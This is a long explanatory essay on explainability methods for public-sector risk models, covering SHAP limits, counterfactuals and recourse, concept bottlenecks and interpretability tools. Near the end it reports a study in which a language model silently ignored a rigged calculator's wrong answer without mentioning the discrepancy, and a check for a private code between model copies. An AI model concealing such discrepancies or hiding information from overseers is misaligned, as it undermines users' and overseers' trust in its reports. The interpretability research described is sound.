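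Changing the model can alter an explanation as much as changing the attribution method. Researchers compared a linear regression and a random forest on a diabetes dataset. The models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations differed for a chosen patient on whom they agreed. The researchers also trained two classifiers on a breast cancer dataset, one properly, to 96% accuracy, and the other on randomly shuffled diagnoses. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart, so a plausible-looking chart is weak evidence that a model has learned anything.

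These examples each come from a single record and do not measure how often the methods disagree. For other records, the methods gave similar answers. Bordt and colleagues accept that the methods measure different things and need not give the same answer, and they see this as the central problem. They argue that a complicated model has no unique "true reason" for an explanation to match, so nobody can show that one reasonable method is more correct than another. An agency that reports "the main reasons" from one method has chosen among methods and ought to disclose that choice.

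### What a share says about the model's behaviour

People usually take a large share to mean that a feature matters to the result, and a share of zero to mean that it does not. *Explainability is Not a Game*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, tests this reading on decision trees small enough to check by hand. One tree predicts how many extra-curricular activities a student takes up. It predicts 1 for every honours student. For other students, it predicts 0 if they don't study arts, and 4 or 7 if they do, depending on whether their home is rural or urban.

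An honours student in the sciences from an urban home receives a prediction of 1, which her honours status alone guarantees. But if every combination of facts is equally common, SHAP assigns exactly 0 to her honours status, −0.5 to her field of study and about 0.08 to her home. Honours status lowers the prediction for arts students and raises it for science students, and the two effects cancel. SHAP has correctly divided the gap between her prediction and the average of about 1.42, but the zero does not mean that her honours status was irrelevant.

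The sign of a share can also mislead, even in a model with a single feature, where the SHAP share is the claimant's score minus the average score. Suppose such a model gives 20, 40, 70, 60 and 50 points for zero, one, two, three and four recent moves, and the average score is 40. A claimant with three moves scores 60, so her share is +20, yet a fourth move would lower her score to 50.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general result of this kind for methods that are "complete" and "linear", as SHAP and integrated gradients are. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the score and its baseline average. It is linear if, when a model has no interactions between features, each feature's share is the same as if that feature were considered alone.

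The theorem limits how well a user who sees only the shares can tell whether the score near this claimant rises or falls as one feature increases. The measure is the user's success rate on the hardest rising model plus the success rate on the hardest falling model. A coin flip scores 50% on each, for a total of 100%, and no method of reading the shares can guarantee a higher total. The proof keeps any chosen behaviour near the claimant and changes the model further away, where some of the comparison population lies, until the feature's share reaches any chosen value.

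The result requires that the feature can vary continuously around the claimant's value and that part of the comparison population lies outside that neighbourhood. The type of model must also be flexible enough to bend in this way, as neural networks of reasonable size are. Linear models lack this flexibility, and the standard methods all give the right answer for them. The guarantee also concerns the worst case, so users might do better on models trained in practice.

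Bilodeau and colleagues checked this on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They trained ten neural networks on each and tested how well each method could predict whether a small increase in one feature would raise the output, and whether the output was especially sensitive to small changes in that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the tests. LIME and plain slopes sometimes did much better on tables, perhaps because those networks had learned fairly simple functions, but every method was near chance on images. The tests covered changes of up to a tenth of a feature's range, so they are relevant to advice such as "lower this and your score will fall". They do not show that SHAP is wrong about how a person differs from the average.

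### When an explanation rules something out

Many public-sector models are built from decision trees, which are outside the flexible class in that theorem. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, cover trees and start with the more basic question of when an explanation is informative at all. Suppose a claimant knows the type of model the agency uses and her own score. Many models fit both facts. They call an explanation *informative* if it rules out some pattern of scores for other people that those facts left possible.

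For decision trees with no limit on depth, they proved that SHAP explanations do not rule out any such pattern. The shares depend only on the overall average score and on the scores of people who match the claimant exactly on at least one feature. A deep enough tree can assign any scores to any finite sample of other people without changing those quantities, so collecting more explanations does not help the claimant. The proof assumes features that vary continuously, such as exact income, so it does not apply directly to the yes/no facts in the running example.

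The same paper also identifies conditions under which attributions are informative. SHAP is informative if the recipient knows that the tree makes at most K splits on the way to any score, because the tree can then produce at most 2^K different scores, which is less freedom than the negative proof requires. Slopes are informative when the model's slope cannot change too quickly. For an additive model, in which each feature contributes through its own separate curve, SHAP recovers every contribution exactly, minus its average, but these shares are informative about other people only if the curves are reasonably simple.

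Agencies could act on this by publishing a limit on the model's complexity alongside the explanation, but it is less clear how much that would help in practice. A model that adds up 100 trees, each four questions deep, is equivalent to one tree at most 400 questions deep. This limit makes SHAP technically informative, but with up to 2^400 possible scores, the model could still behave in almost any way. Günther and colleagues have not yet measured how much information an explanation carries. Their standard is also strict, since it counts only what a recipient can rule out with certainty. A claimant who guesses that the model treats similar people similarly may often be right, but the explanation gives her no grounds to rely on that guess.

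### Ranking correlated features

Officials often want only the order of the reasons, which might seem easier to get right than the exact shares. *The Attribution Impossibility (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026)* proves that correlated features can make even this impossible. The theorem concerns three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful if it matches the importance of the features in the model it describes.
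- It is stable if it stays the same when the agency retrains the model.
- It is complete if it puts every pair of features in order. (This differs from "complete" in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, which is about shares adding up.)

The earlier records, in which A and B are identical, are enough to follow the four-line proof. The formulas 10 + 70A and 10 + 70B fit those records equally well. A faithful ranking puts A first for the first formula and B first for the second. A stable ranking must give the same order for both, so it must either be wrong for one formula or leave A and B tied. The theorem assumes only that training can produce models that rank the pair in opposite orders.

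To measure how often that happens, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements in training. In 52 datasets (68%), at least one pair of correlated features swapped places in more than 10% of the models. This happened in 40 of the 43 datasets with 20 or more features. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated types of income, 43.2% of rejected applicants got a different top reason depending on which of 25 models produced it.

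Correlation alone does not make feature rankings unstable. In real loan data from Lending Club, three pairs of features were correlated, but none was unstable because one feature in each pair clearly mattered more. Public benchmarks may also differ from an agency's data. An agency that keeps the same model will get the same SHAP ranking each time it computes the shares exactly. When it retrains the model, however, a claimant whose circumstances have not changed can receive a different main reason.

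Caraker and colleagues recommend training many models, averaging the importance of each feature, and reporting near-equal features as ties. In the loan simulation, this made every top reason stable. But the average describes many possible models, and only one of them scored the applicant. The average is useful to an auditor who wants to know which features generally matter in the data, but a feature it ranks highly may have had little influence on the score of a person disputing a decision.

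### Providers, recipients and direct queries

The difficulties so far arise even when everyone is trying to be helpful. Bordt and colleagues distinguish these cooperative contexts, which include model development and much scientific research, from adversarial ones. In an adversarial context, the provider and the recipient of an explanation want different things. Their main example is a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may challenge it. A benefit agency explaining a reduced award to someone who may appeal is in a similar position. The provider can influence which explanation the recipient sees, and the recipient usually has no way to tell. Because several explanations may be equally defensible, an outside examiner would struggle to show that the provider had chosen the wrong one.

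They also argue that checking an explanation requires being able to submit records to the model and see the scores. An examiner who can do that does not need the explanation and should test the model directly. In the running example, an examiner could not tell the scorecard from the learned model by the shares of 40 and 30, but could do so with one query. Removing the change of address from the claimant's record gives a score of 50 under the scorecard and 30 under the learned model.

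Bilodeau and colleagues show that querying a model directly can come with guarantees if the question is precise. In their example, an examiner wants to know whether a 5% change in any of ten features can move the output by more than 1%. If the rate at which the output can change has a known limit, about 20,000 queries will detect such an effect more than 90% of the time, with no false positives. A computer can often run that many queries in minutes, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features examined together.

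This argument is strongest for auditors and courts that can demand access. Most claimants cannot run queries, and an imperfect explanation may be the only information they get. Querying also does not show whether the record itself is correct.

### Finding errors during development

Developers are best placed to use attribution because they want the truth about the model and can check what they find. Sundararajan et al. list debugging as one purpose of their method. Günther et al. and Bordt et al. accept that use despite their criticisms.

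Data leakage, as with the late police rulings described earlier, is a good example. A benefit agency could have the same problem if its historical records include a field for whether it sent an overpayment letter. The agency sends letters only after a review has found an error, so the field almost reveals the outcome. If the model adds 60 points for a letter and 5% of past claims have one, the field gets a SHAP share of 57 points (60 × 0.95) on each claim with a letter. It will be at or near the top of the list for claim after claim. The developer can then look up when the agency sends the letters, delete the field, retrain the model and see how far its accuracy falls.

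The share doesn't have to be exactly right for this purpose, because the chart only has to direct attention to a suspicious field, and checking a false lead takes about an hour. A chart in which no field stands out is weaker evidence about leakage, because several fields that record the same late event may divide the credit between them. A developer who wants to rule out leakage still has to check when each field was filled in.

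## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation identifies the changes to a claimant's record that would have kept her claim out of the review pile, which a list of SHAP shares does not do. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got it on £45,000. The paper proposes such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one in future, without any account of the model's inner workings. The idea has some legal weight in the EU, whose Court of Justice has mentioned variations in a person's data as a possible form of explanation.

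A counterfactual gives one definite fact about the model, which is its result for one other record. SHAP shares may not give even that, because Günther and colleagues proved that they can be consistent with any pattern of scores for other people.

### Finding the nearest different decision

Whereas training adjusts a model's weights, Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the person's record, looking for the altered record x′ that makes this total as small as possible:

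λ × (f(x′) − target)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual record, x′ is the altered one, f(x′) is the model's score for x′, and d(x, x′) measures how far apart the two records are. The number λ sets the penalty for missing the target score. The software finds the best x′, raises λ, and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. Because this search can stop at a mediocre answer, the researchers run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

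The answer depends heavily on d, which has to compare changes in pounds with changes in months. They suggest dividing the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance between people's values and the middle value:

d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |x_k − x′_k| ÷ MAD_k

A change of £100 then counts for little if incomes vary widely. Adding up absolute rather than squared differences also tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

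They tried several distance measures on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. The table shows the changes that would have raised one student's prediction from below average to average.

| Distance used | Grade-point average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| None (actual record) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
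| Squared differences, adjusted for each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences divided by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

American grade-point averages usually stop at around 4, so the first suggestion is impossible. The search also gave race, which the data record as 0 or 1, values such as 0.3 and −0.4. The researchers fixed this by trying each permitted value in turn and keeping the result closer to the student's original data. For the two black students among their five examples, the final counterfactual raised the exam score and changed the student's race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depend on race. The other three counterfactuals did not change race, but race may still have affected those students' predictions, because a counterfactual covers only some of the facts that matter.

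The suggested distance can't be calculated for a yes/no fact if more than half of people share the same value, because the median absolute deviation (MAD) is then 0 and the formula divides by it. An agency that records only irregular income (A) and a recent change of address (B) would have to choose the weights itself.

### Two answers and a clerical error

Suppose the agency gives both changes the same weight. Under the learned model, the claimant with both facts would have scored 20 with a regular income, or 30 without the change of address. Either change would have kept her below the review threshold of 60, so the two counterfactuals are equally good, and which one she receives may depend on an arbitrary detail of the software. The scorecard gives the same two counterfactuals (with scores of 40 and 50), so they do not show which model the agency used or whether the two facts interact.

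Now suppose she never moved, and a clerk entered someone else's new address on her file. Both counterfactuals are still true of the model, and neither shows that the record is wrong. If the agency's letter mentions the address, she will probably notice the mistake. If it mentions her income, she may spend months looking for steadier work when a phone call would have corrected the address.

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several different counterfactuals, which would work here. They also argue that counterfactuals help people find errors, because someone contesting a decision might otherwise have to check tens of thousands of items. This is a fair point about large files, but a short list of counterfactuals drawn from hundreds of features can easily omit the incorrect field.

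### Advice a person can follow

The letter about income offers recourse, which assumes that the decision was correct. The claimant with the wrong address needs contestability instead.

To make recourse practical, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, restrict the search to changes that the person can make:

minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) being the desired decision and a belonging to A(x)

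The action a is a set of changes to the record x, and A(x) contains only the changes open to that person. It can exclude changes to age, and allow someone to gain a doctorate but not to lose one. For linear models, the software finds the easiest action that would change the decision or proves that none exists. In experiments, this took less than a tenth of a second per person. The search by Wachter and colleagues does not limit suggestions to feasible changes, and if it finds nothing, a feasible change that would alter the decision may still exist.

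An agency could run this test before adopting a model, to find out how many people the model would leave without recourse. Even a perfectly readable model can fail the test. If the scorecard gave 50 points for being under 25, on top of the 10 that everyone gets, every claimant under 25 would go to review whatever she did.

Features also do not correspond neatly to actions. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, describe a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant told he needs a higher income may take a better-paid job, but this resets his length of employment to zero, and the lender may refuse him again. If he waits for a pay rise instead, both figures improve and he needs a smaller rise than the explanation stated. They also point out that the spread of incomes in the training data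 does not show how hard it is for this applicant to earn more.

Advice can also stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that screens applicants for programming jobs. Its model favours applicants with a master's degree and those who are active on GitHub, a code-sharing site. A degree teaches programming, but anyone can install a tool that fakes daily activity. If many rejected applicants do so, activity no longer predicts skill, the company retrains its model, and the same applicants are rejected again. The researchers therefore recommend advice that changes only the causes of the outcome, such as training, and not its symptoms, such as GitHub activity. In their experiments, such advice remained valid in a wide range of settings, while standard counterfactuals often did not.

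Counterfactual explanations can create a serious problem for benefit checks. A claimant who learns that a change of address triggered her review might report her next move late. Her risk score would fall, but her record would be wrong, and the agency would have encouraged the kind of error it was trying to find.

### Similar people, opposite advice

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves that no attribution method can always be useful for recourse and also give people with nearly identical records the nearly identical advice they might expect. The paper treats an explanation as a direction in which to change a record. A method is *recourse sensitive* if this direction points towards a good enough result whenever the person can reach one. It is *robust* if a small change in the record never causes an abrupt change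 in the direction. Under mild conditions, whatever the person wants from the score, there is a model for which no method has both properties.

A model with one input, x, and a score of x² shows why. Suppose a person wants to raise the score by 1 and can change x by at most 2. If x is below −0.75, only a decrease works, and if x is above 0.75, only an increase does. In between, either works. An arrow showing which way to change x must therefore be negative below −0.75 and positive above 0.75. If the arrow changes continuously with x, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction even though both directions would work.

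The result extends to counterfactuals because the difference between the actual record and the altered one is also an arrow. The nearest counterfactual always provides recourse if the person has any, so only robustness can fail. It fails where a record has more than one nearest counterfactual. Suppose an agency reviews people who work between 10 and 20 hours a week. The smallest change that avoids review is to drop below 10 hours for someone who works 14, and to go above 20 for someone who works 16. Both pieces of advice would work, but two colleagues who compared their letters would find it hard to take them seriously, because their hours are similar and the advice is opposite.

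Linear models avoid this problem when people only want the favourable decision and can change any feature, but Fokkema and colleagues expect it in most of the more complicated models used in practice. They would put recourse ahead of robustness if an agency has to choose. They also suggest telling people all the available options instead of only the nearest one, so each of the two colleagues in the example would learn about both.

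### Which mistakes a counterfactual can expose

Recourse assumes that the agency is right and wants to help. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, consider people who think the decision was a mistake and face an institution that may prefer not to find out. Huang and Grote look for information strong enough to trigger a review of the decision, a lower standard than proving it should be overturned. They discuss three kinds of mistake.

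A counterfactual can expose discrimination if the person receives the right one. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs, and software that used a personality test screened him out. To build a case, he needed to know that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness had lowered the result but had little bearing on the work. Someone told "If you were white, you would have been offered an interview" would need much less further evidence.

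A search designed for recourse will leave out counterfactuals that change characteristics such as race or sex, because nobody can act on them. A person may also need many counterfactuals to check whether changing these characteristics would have changed the decision. A model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Checking every combination of changes takes 7 counterfactuals for three yes/no characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

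When a model relies on a pattern that does not fit a particular person, a counterfactual can help reveal the problem, but mostly to people with expert knowledge. Suppose a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and would not have predicted this if he ate meat or dairy. The pattern is sensible, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual shows him that the model relied on his diet, but he needs some medical knowledge to see why the pattern does not apply to him.

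Counterfactuals are a poor tool for finding errors in a person's record. If a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its figure for her debts is out of date, a counterfactual about her debts would alert her, but she might be given a different one. Huang and Grote think the bank should show her the record and ask whether it is correct. This would also have caught the claimant's wrong address, and it requires no explanation of the model. But it works only for fields that people can check, which excludes most of the phone features in Togo.

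Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals, to make them more useful for contesting decisions. Behm could have asked about his test result and then about his race, instead of learning that he would have got the job with a PhD. Letting people choose also makes it harder for an institution to pick only the explanations that suit it. Wachter and colleagues had earlier suggested a software interface through which individuals or auditors could request counterfactuals.

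Limiting the number of queries protects privacy, because with enough of them someone could reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from it. But a claimant with ten queries and 400 features has to guess well which changes to test. Huang and Grote therefore want her to have an expert adviser who knows the model and has seen similar cases. With an adviser, the method is no longer cheap, and they leave open how much cost is acceptable. They also warn that people who are already well off are best placed to game a model once they learn how it works.

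### Evidence that could overturn a decision

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) set a higher standard in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* and ask what evidence should make an institution reverse its decision. Their test is whether the decision was correct by the institution's own rules, given the person's true features and the level of risk the institution had chosen to accept.

A counterfactual explanation can make a decision look wrong without showing that it was. Using a standard German credit dataset, researchers found an applicant whom a model refused a loan of 1,344 but would have accepted if he had asked for 38 more. It seems absurd to treat the two requests differently, and if both deserve the same answer, the model is wrong about one of them. But the error may be accepting the larger loan, in which case the model was right to refuse the smaller one.

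The researchers prove similar results for LIME and for Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which a model's decision almost never changes. When these explanations conflict with a sound intuition, they can show that the model makes an error somewhere near the person's record. That is weak evidence about the person, because most models make errors somewhere. The credit example is also a poor guide to how often such oddities occur, because it comes from a decision tree that the researchers allowed to overfit. The tree was 68% accurate on data where approving everyone would be right 70% of the time.

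Their argument does not rule out using counterfactuals to show discrimination, because they deliberately set ethical objections aside and consider only whether the decision was accurate. Someone rejected because of her race can object even if the prediction about her was right.

They identify three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal:

- **Equally good models disagree.** The agency could train 100 models by the same procedure, varying only choices such as the random seed. If 70 would review the claimant and 30 would not, the procedure gets her case wrong at least 30% of the time, whichever answer is right. This assumes that her record is accurate, and it does not show that the model in use is one of those that got her wrong.
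- **The record is wrong.** If the claimant proves that she never moved, her score falls from 80 to 30. The agency then has to drop the review or admit that it does not trust its own model. To use this argument, she needs to see her record and to test the corrected version.
- **The model left something out.** A professor who suspects a student of cheating can look at earlier drafts of the essay. A claimant might similarly have a letter from her employer explaining that her pay stops during school holidays. Since the model has no input for the letter, a person has to decide how much it should count, and the two sides may end up negotiating.

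The last two would help many claimants, and agencies already know how to correct records and read letters. But Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the institution wants to get the decision right. They don't say who should supply the evidence or mediate when the institution's interests conflict with the person's.

### When a caseworker gives the reasons

Some critics say that demands for explanation hold software to a higher standard than officials. Several of the objections above would also apply to a caseworker who chose claims by reading the files. If she picked a claim because the claimant had both an irregular income and a change of address, she could honestly give either as the reason, and could choose the one that is harder to dispute. The wrong address would lead her to the same error as the model, and showing the claimant's file to the claimant would be the remedy in both cases.

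An agency can test a model more easily than a caseworker. It can correct the address, run the model again and see exactly what the output would have been, whereas a caseworker can only say what she thinks she would have done, and she may be mistaken. The agency could also ask 100 caseworkers to judge the same file to check whether they agree, but it could hardly afford to do so for every complaint.

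When a claimant brings new evidence, such as an employer's letter, a caseworker has the advantage over a model because she can read it, ask about it and change her mind. An agency that lets a model decide alone would need to assign someone to review new evidence.

Public bodies often use both, and Huang and Grote set this case aside as more complicated. An official may misuse a good prediction or make up for a bad one, so the person also needs to know what the official did with the prediction. Suppose the model selects the claimant because of the wrong address, and the caseworker then finds undeclared earnings and cuts her award. A counterfactual about the address explains why the agency looked at her claim, but correcting the address would not restore the money. To challenge the cut, she needs the caseworker's reasons. If the caseworker knew about the score of 80, it may have made the caseworker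 less willing to accept an innocent explanation for the earnings. No counterfactual about the model would show that.

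## Translating internal representations and model reasoning into words

An official can tell a claimant in words why he picked her file. Researchers have tried to get verbal explanations from neural networks in two ways. Some name the quantities that a network computes internally. Others ask a language model, a network trained to produce text, to write down the reasons for its own output.

Most methods for naming internal quantities examine layers of units, so they suit networks that process images, text or long records, such as the one that produced the 128 unexplained numbers in the Sri Lankan poverty maps. They can't be applied to the police models in Charlotte-Mecklenburg and Chicago, which are collections of decision trees, or to the child-welfare model, which is a weighted sum.

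### Testing for a concept the analyst has chosen

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). It measures how a trained network's output responds to a concept that the network's designers may never have considered. It uses activations, which are the values of the units in a layer for a particular case, and has four steps:

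1. The analyst collects examples of the concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and a set of random counterexamples. Some of the experiments used only about 30 images.
2. Software runs both sets through the network and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations in one layer. The direction at right angles to the dividing line, pointing towards the concept, is the concept activation vector, v.
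3. For each case in a class, such as every picture of a zebra, the software calculates how steeply the class score rises if the activations move a little way along v. This is the sensitivity, or (slope of the score with respect to the activations) · v.
4. The TCAV score is the share of cases in the class with a positive sensitivity.

A direction can be more useful than a single unit, as in the earlier example where one unit holds P + Q and the other holds P − Q. Let P be unstable housing and Q irregular income, each 0 or 1. If the analyst's examples of unstable housing and the counterexamples both include people with and without irregular incomes, the classifier learns the direction (1, 1). Moving along this direction changes P but not Q, although neither unit holds P by itself.

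Suppose the network's score is 10 + 20 × (first unit) − 20 × (second unit), which equals 10 + 40Q. The score does not depend on housing, and its slope along (1, 1) is correctly zero. But an analyst might take all the examples from people who have both problems and all the counterexamples from people who have neither. The classifier then finds the direction (1, 0), along which the score rises for every claimant. The TCAV score for "unstable housing" is therefore 1, the highest possible, even though the model uses only income.

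In TCAV, the analyst chooses the name for each concept, and how well that name fits the learned direction depends on the examples used to define it. Kim and colleagues suggest checking what a direction represents by sorting other images by how closely they match it. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a "CEO" direction, the top three were pinstripes. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a "model women" direction, pictures of women ranked highest.

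A random collection of images also produces a direction. To screen out meaningless directions, TCAV repeats the training, typically 500 times with different random counterexamples, and keeps a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. This test would not catch the mistake about housing, because the misleading direction would be much the same each time.

The method confirmed that red mattered for fire engines and stripes for zebras in two widely used image classifiers. Its results also closely matched the right answer on a dataset built so that the researchers knew roughly what the network relied on. When they applied it to a model that predicts diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, it gave some insight into where the model differed from a specialist's knowledge.

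For a public body, TCAV is more useful in an audit than in a letter to a claimant, because the score describes a whole class of cases. The score also reflects only the direction of each effect, so a concept that adds a hundredth of a point to every flagged claim gets the same score of 1 as one that adds 30 points.

### Building the concepts in

Instead of looking for concepts in a finished network, developers can make the network use them. A concept bottleneck model works in two stages, as *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) sets out:

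file → concepts C₁, …, C_L → prediction

A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. The first predicts a list of named concepts from the case file, and the second predicts the outcome from those concepts alone. The developers choose the concepts before training, and somebody has to label past cases with each one. An agency might have staff read several thousand old files and record whether each one shows unstable housing, irregular income or a missing document.

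This design is appealing for casework because a caseworker who sees that the model has wrongly marked a claimant's housing as unstable can change that one entry and recompute the score. The claimant can also dispute a statement about her housing, which she could hardly do with a principal component. Developers can check the labels by comparing the first stage's output with staff's answers on files not used to train it.

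Passing that check does not guarantee that the second stage uses the concepts as a reader would. The first stage usually produces a soft label for each concept, which is a probability such as 0.73 for unstable housing. Rounding it to yes or no gives a hard label. A soft label can carry information beyond the concept it is named for, which researchers call concept leakage.

Suppose staff have marked two groups of past claimants, both the same size, as having unstable housing. The first stage gives the two groups slightly different values because their files differ in other ways.

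| Group, all labelled "unstable housing" | Bottleneck value | Past claims that contained an error |
|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0.88 | 10% |
| Irregular income | 0.73 | 30% |

The second stage can learn to treat 0.73 as riskier than 0.88. It is then using irregular income, even if the agency left income off the list of concepts. A caseworker would probably read 0.73 as weaker evidence of unstable housing than 0.88, and so as lower risk. If the claimant confirmed that her housing was unstable and the caseworker changed 0.73 to 1, her risk score might fall.

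*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) gives a formula for the amount of leakage:

leakage = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here y is the outcome, c the hard label, ĉ the soft one, and H the remaining uncertainty about y, in bits. Everyone in the table has the same hard label, and 20% of their claims contained an error, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty. Also knowing the soft value reduces this to about 0.675 bits, so the leakage is about 0.047 bits. That is a small part of the total uncertainty, but the soft value separates a group with a 10% error rate from one with a 30% rate.

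*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes two forms of leakage. In inter-concept leakage, a concept's value contains information about other concepts. In task leakage, it contains information about the outcome that the concept itself does not provide. The value 0.73 contains both kinds of information. Some designs also add an unlabelled channel alongside the concepts, which lets information bypass the bottleneck directly.

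Training the first stage separately, without the outcome data, does not necessarily prevent leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that soft labels still carried much more information than the concepts, even when the concepts were irrelevant to the task. To separate yes from no, the first stage has to place each case at some distance from a dividing line. Those distances preserve part of the layout of the original data, which the second stage can use.

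In a more recent check, reported in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), researchers shuffled the concept labels among images, so that one image got another's labels, and retrained each model. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance, which is 10% accuracy on one image collection and 1% on the other. The model with hard labels and the paper's own design stayed at or near chance. A stochastic bottleneck, which models the concepts jointly, reached 5% on the second collection. A "label-free" model was almost as accurate with the shuffled labels as with the real ones, so its accuracy cannot have depended much on its concept names.

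The paper also replaces the model's concept predictions with the true ones. If accuracy drops, the second stage was using information other than the concepts. An agency could run either check on its own files, although shuffling requires retraining the model.

Rounding to hard labels removes most of the room for leakage, but the second stage can no longer distinguish doubtful concept predictions from confident ones, because scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes". An agency that wants to show claimants concept names should probably accept this loss, because a named reason that stands for an undisclosed fact is worse than a slightly less accurate score.

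### Components that training finds

Both methods can find only concepts that somebody thought of beforehand. A sparse autoencoder starts with the activations and looks for a set of recurring components from which it can rebuild them. Researchers usually call these components "features", but they are internal to the model, unlike the input features discussed so far. The autoencoder approximates each activation vector h as a weighted sum:

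h ≈ constant + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a direction of length 1, and each a is the strength of that component in the case at hand, which is zero or more. Training chooses the directions, and a rule for calculating the strengths, to make this total small across many cases:

(distance between h and its approximation)² + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

The second part penalises using many components at once, so most strengths are zero in any given case, which is what "sparse" means. There can be many more components than units, which allows for networks that store more concepts than they have units.

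In the example with two units, unstable housing moves the activations by (1, 1) and irregular income by (1, −1). If the two usually occur separately, the autoencoder can find both directions and a person can name them. If they usually occur together, the activations are mostly (2, 0). Building (2, 0) from the two separate components requires a total strength of 2.83, while a single component along (1, 0) requires only 2. The penalty therefore favours a single component for the combination, and the agency's files again have no name for it.

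In this approach, the model learns its components during training, and they are named afterward. A person or another language model looks at the cases that activate a component most strongly and proposes a name for it. A reasonable way to check the name is to use it to predict which new cases will activate the component, then change the component's strength and see whether the output changes as expected. Looking only at the strongest cases is risky, because a component that activates most strongly on letters about evictions may also activate weakly on every letter that contains a date.

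In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6, a language model made by Anthropic, an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. One of its labelled components, for "ends in 91", was active before the model used the calculator and outweighed another for "ends in 92", so the model had worked out its own answer and kept it.

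The same researchers point out that sparse autoencoders can miss concepts in unpredictable ways, that their components are sometimes difficult to label, and that any explanation has to be a weighted sum of items from a fixed list. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported disappointing results on the practical task of detecting harmful requests, where simple linear classifiers did better than ones built on sparse components.

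### Concepts that have no word yet

An unnamed component of a network may be noise, or it may be a real pattern that people have had no reason to name. In 2017, Kim and colleagues described interpreting a network as translating between its internal quantities and human concepts. They accepted that a translation might not explain everything the network does and would never cover every human concept.

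In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025), Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people and machines have different concepts, so existing words will sometimes be too vague or wrong, and people should coin new ones. A good new word would be general enough to reuse in many situations and specific enough to convey something precise. As a demonstration, they taught a language model new words for properties of its own answers, such as length, and used the words to control those properties.

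Professions often coin words for new concepts. Few people had a use for the phrase "credit utilisation" before lenders began to calculate it, and now borrowers look it up. But that term has a published formula that anyone can apply to a bank statement. A word for a component inside a network could be defined only by reference to that network, and the component might not exist after retraining. New words could help auditors who spend months with one model. But telling a claimant that her score was high because of her "drellness" would not help her unless the agency could also say which facts in her file produced it and how to show that those facts were wrong.

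### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid the fixed list of components by translating activations into ordinary sentences. Their natural language autoencoder uses two further copies of the language model. One copy receives an activation vector h and writes a description, z. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector. Training adjusts both to minimise the average reconstruction error:

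error = (distance between h and the vector rebuilt from z)²

If the second copy can rebuild the activations from the text, the text must contain much of the information in them. The score for a reconstruction is the share of variation in the activations that it explains, which is 0 for always guessing the average vector and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The formula doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To give them a sensible start, the researchers first trained them on summaries written by another version of Claude, which in effect supplied their initial vocabulary. The researchers then tested for a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which is good evidence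 that the ordinary meaning of the words carried most of the information.

The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. When Claude was partway through a rhyming couplet, the description of its activations mentioned plans to end on "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations. This worked only about half the time. When it did, Claude no longer ended the line with "rabbit" and often used "mouse" or "house" instead.

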